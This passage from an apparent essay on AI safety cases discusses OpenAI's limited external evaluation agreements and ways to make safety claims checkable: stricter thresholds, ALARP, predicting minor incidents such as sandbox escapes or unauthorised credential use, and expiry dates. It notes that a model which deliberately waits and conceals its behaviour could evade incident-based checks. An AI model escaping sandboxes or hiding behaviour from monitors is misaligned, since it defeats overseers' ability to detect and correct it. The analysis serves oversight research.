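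Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot, where the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions.

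Critics compared the agreements with a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. thezvi argues that the agreements fall far short of this, because the engagements are brief, the assessors can't use Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, quoted in the same post, called METR's task "extremely narrow", and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed more. Calvin still thought the projects were a reasonable first step.

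Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and worries that this will discourage other staff from speaking freely to assessors.

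The four assessors can still lower P(¬A) for the parts they examine. Transluce might find that the alignment tests leave out an important situation, and METR might find behaviour that the monitors missed. But OpenAI agrees the scope of each project in advance, so a clean result is little evidence about anything outside that scope, and the worst flaw may well be outside all of the projects' scopes.

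### Weaker claims and predictions that can fail

Sometimes the quickest way to raise confidence is to claim less. Littlewood and Wright point out that the same evidence can support a range of claims, and that stricter claims deserve less confidence. For instance, a developer with a safety margin of 4 could raise the threshold in its claim to 8 times the measurement, which cut the doubt from 8.3% to 0.28% in the earlier illustration. This helps only if a model below the higher threshold is still safe enough for the planned use.

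Narrowing the model's use is often better, because it also reduces the risk. A claim about 50 known companies under close monitoring leaves out most of the attackers that a claim about public release has to cover. But the narrower claim stops applying as soon as the developer adds customers or someone steals the model.

British safety regulation uses a different kind of modest claim, that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A developer can stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest this standard for AI, partly because multiplying even a negligible chance of extinction by an unlimited harm gives an unlimited risk, which no developer could reduce enough. But comparing cost with improvement has the same problem if the harm is unlimited. A developer could also truthfully claim to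 have done everything reasonably practicable and still have a dangerous model, so the claim can't replace an estimate of the risk.

Claims about catastrophes are hard to check because a catastrophe may never happen, or the evidence may come too late to be useful. Ord and colleagues suggest using the argument behind such a claim to predict smaller, more common failures as well. An AI developer could predict how often its models will escape from a sandbox or use credentials without permission, and compare the prediction with its incident records.

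Suppose a safety case implies an average of one serious incident every six months, or 0.5 a quarter. If incidents occur independently, the chance of four or more in one quarter is about 0.2%, so four incidents would be strong evidence that the argument is wrong. A quarter with no incidents would be much weaker evidence that the argument is right, because even a true rate of three a quarter would produce none about 5% of the time. The developer also has to publish the prediction beforehand, or it can explain away any number of incidents afterwards.

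Small failures may not have the same causes as large ones. A model that recklessly gets round obstacles will probably produce many minor incidents first, while one that waits for the right moment may produce none. This check is therefore much better at exposing reckless behaviour than deliberate concealment.

### An expiry date

Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. Another engineer, Tim Kelly, used "shelf-ware" for safety cases that nobody looks at after they are finished. A fixed expiry date makes it harder for a developer to neglect its case, because permission to use the model ends unless someone renews the case.

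An expiry date limits how long people rely on a flawed argument, though it doesn't make the argument any sounder. Suppose the error term of 1.4 in a thousand covers a year, with the risk spread evenly. A case that lasts three months then carries a risk of about 0.35 in a thousand. Renewing it three times without checking anything brings the total for the year back to 1.4. But if reviewers find and fix half of the remaining flaws at each renewal, the total is about 0.65 in a thousand.

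A new tool, a larger group of customers or an incident that the safety case didn't predict can also invalidate the case before its expiry date. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, which lists each known danger and the action required to reduce it. If the log also recorded which claims in the safety case depend on each entry, the developer could see which parts of the argument a new incident had undermined and stop relying on them immediately.
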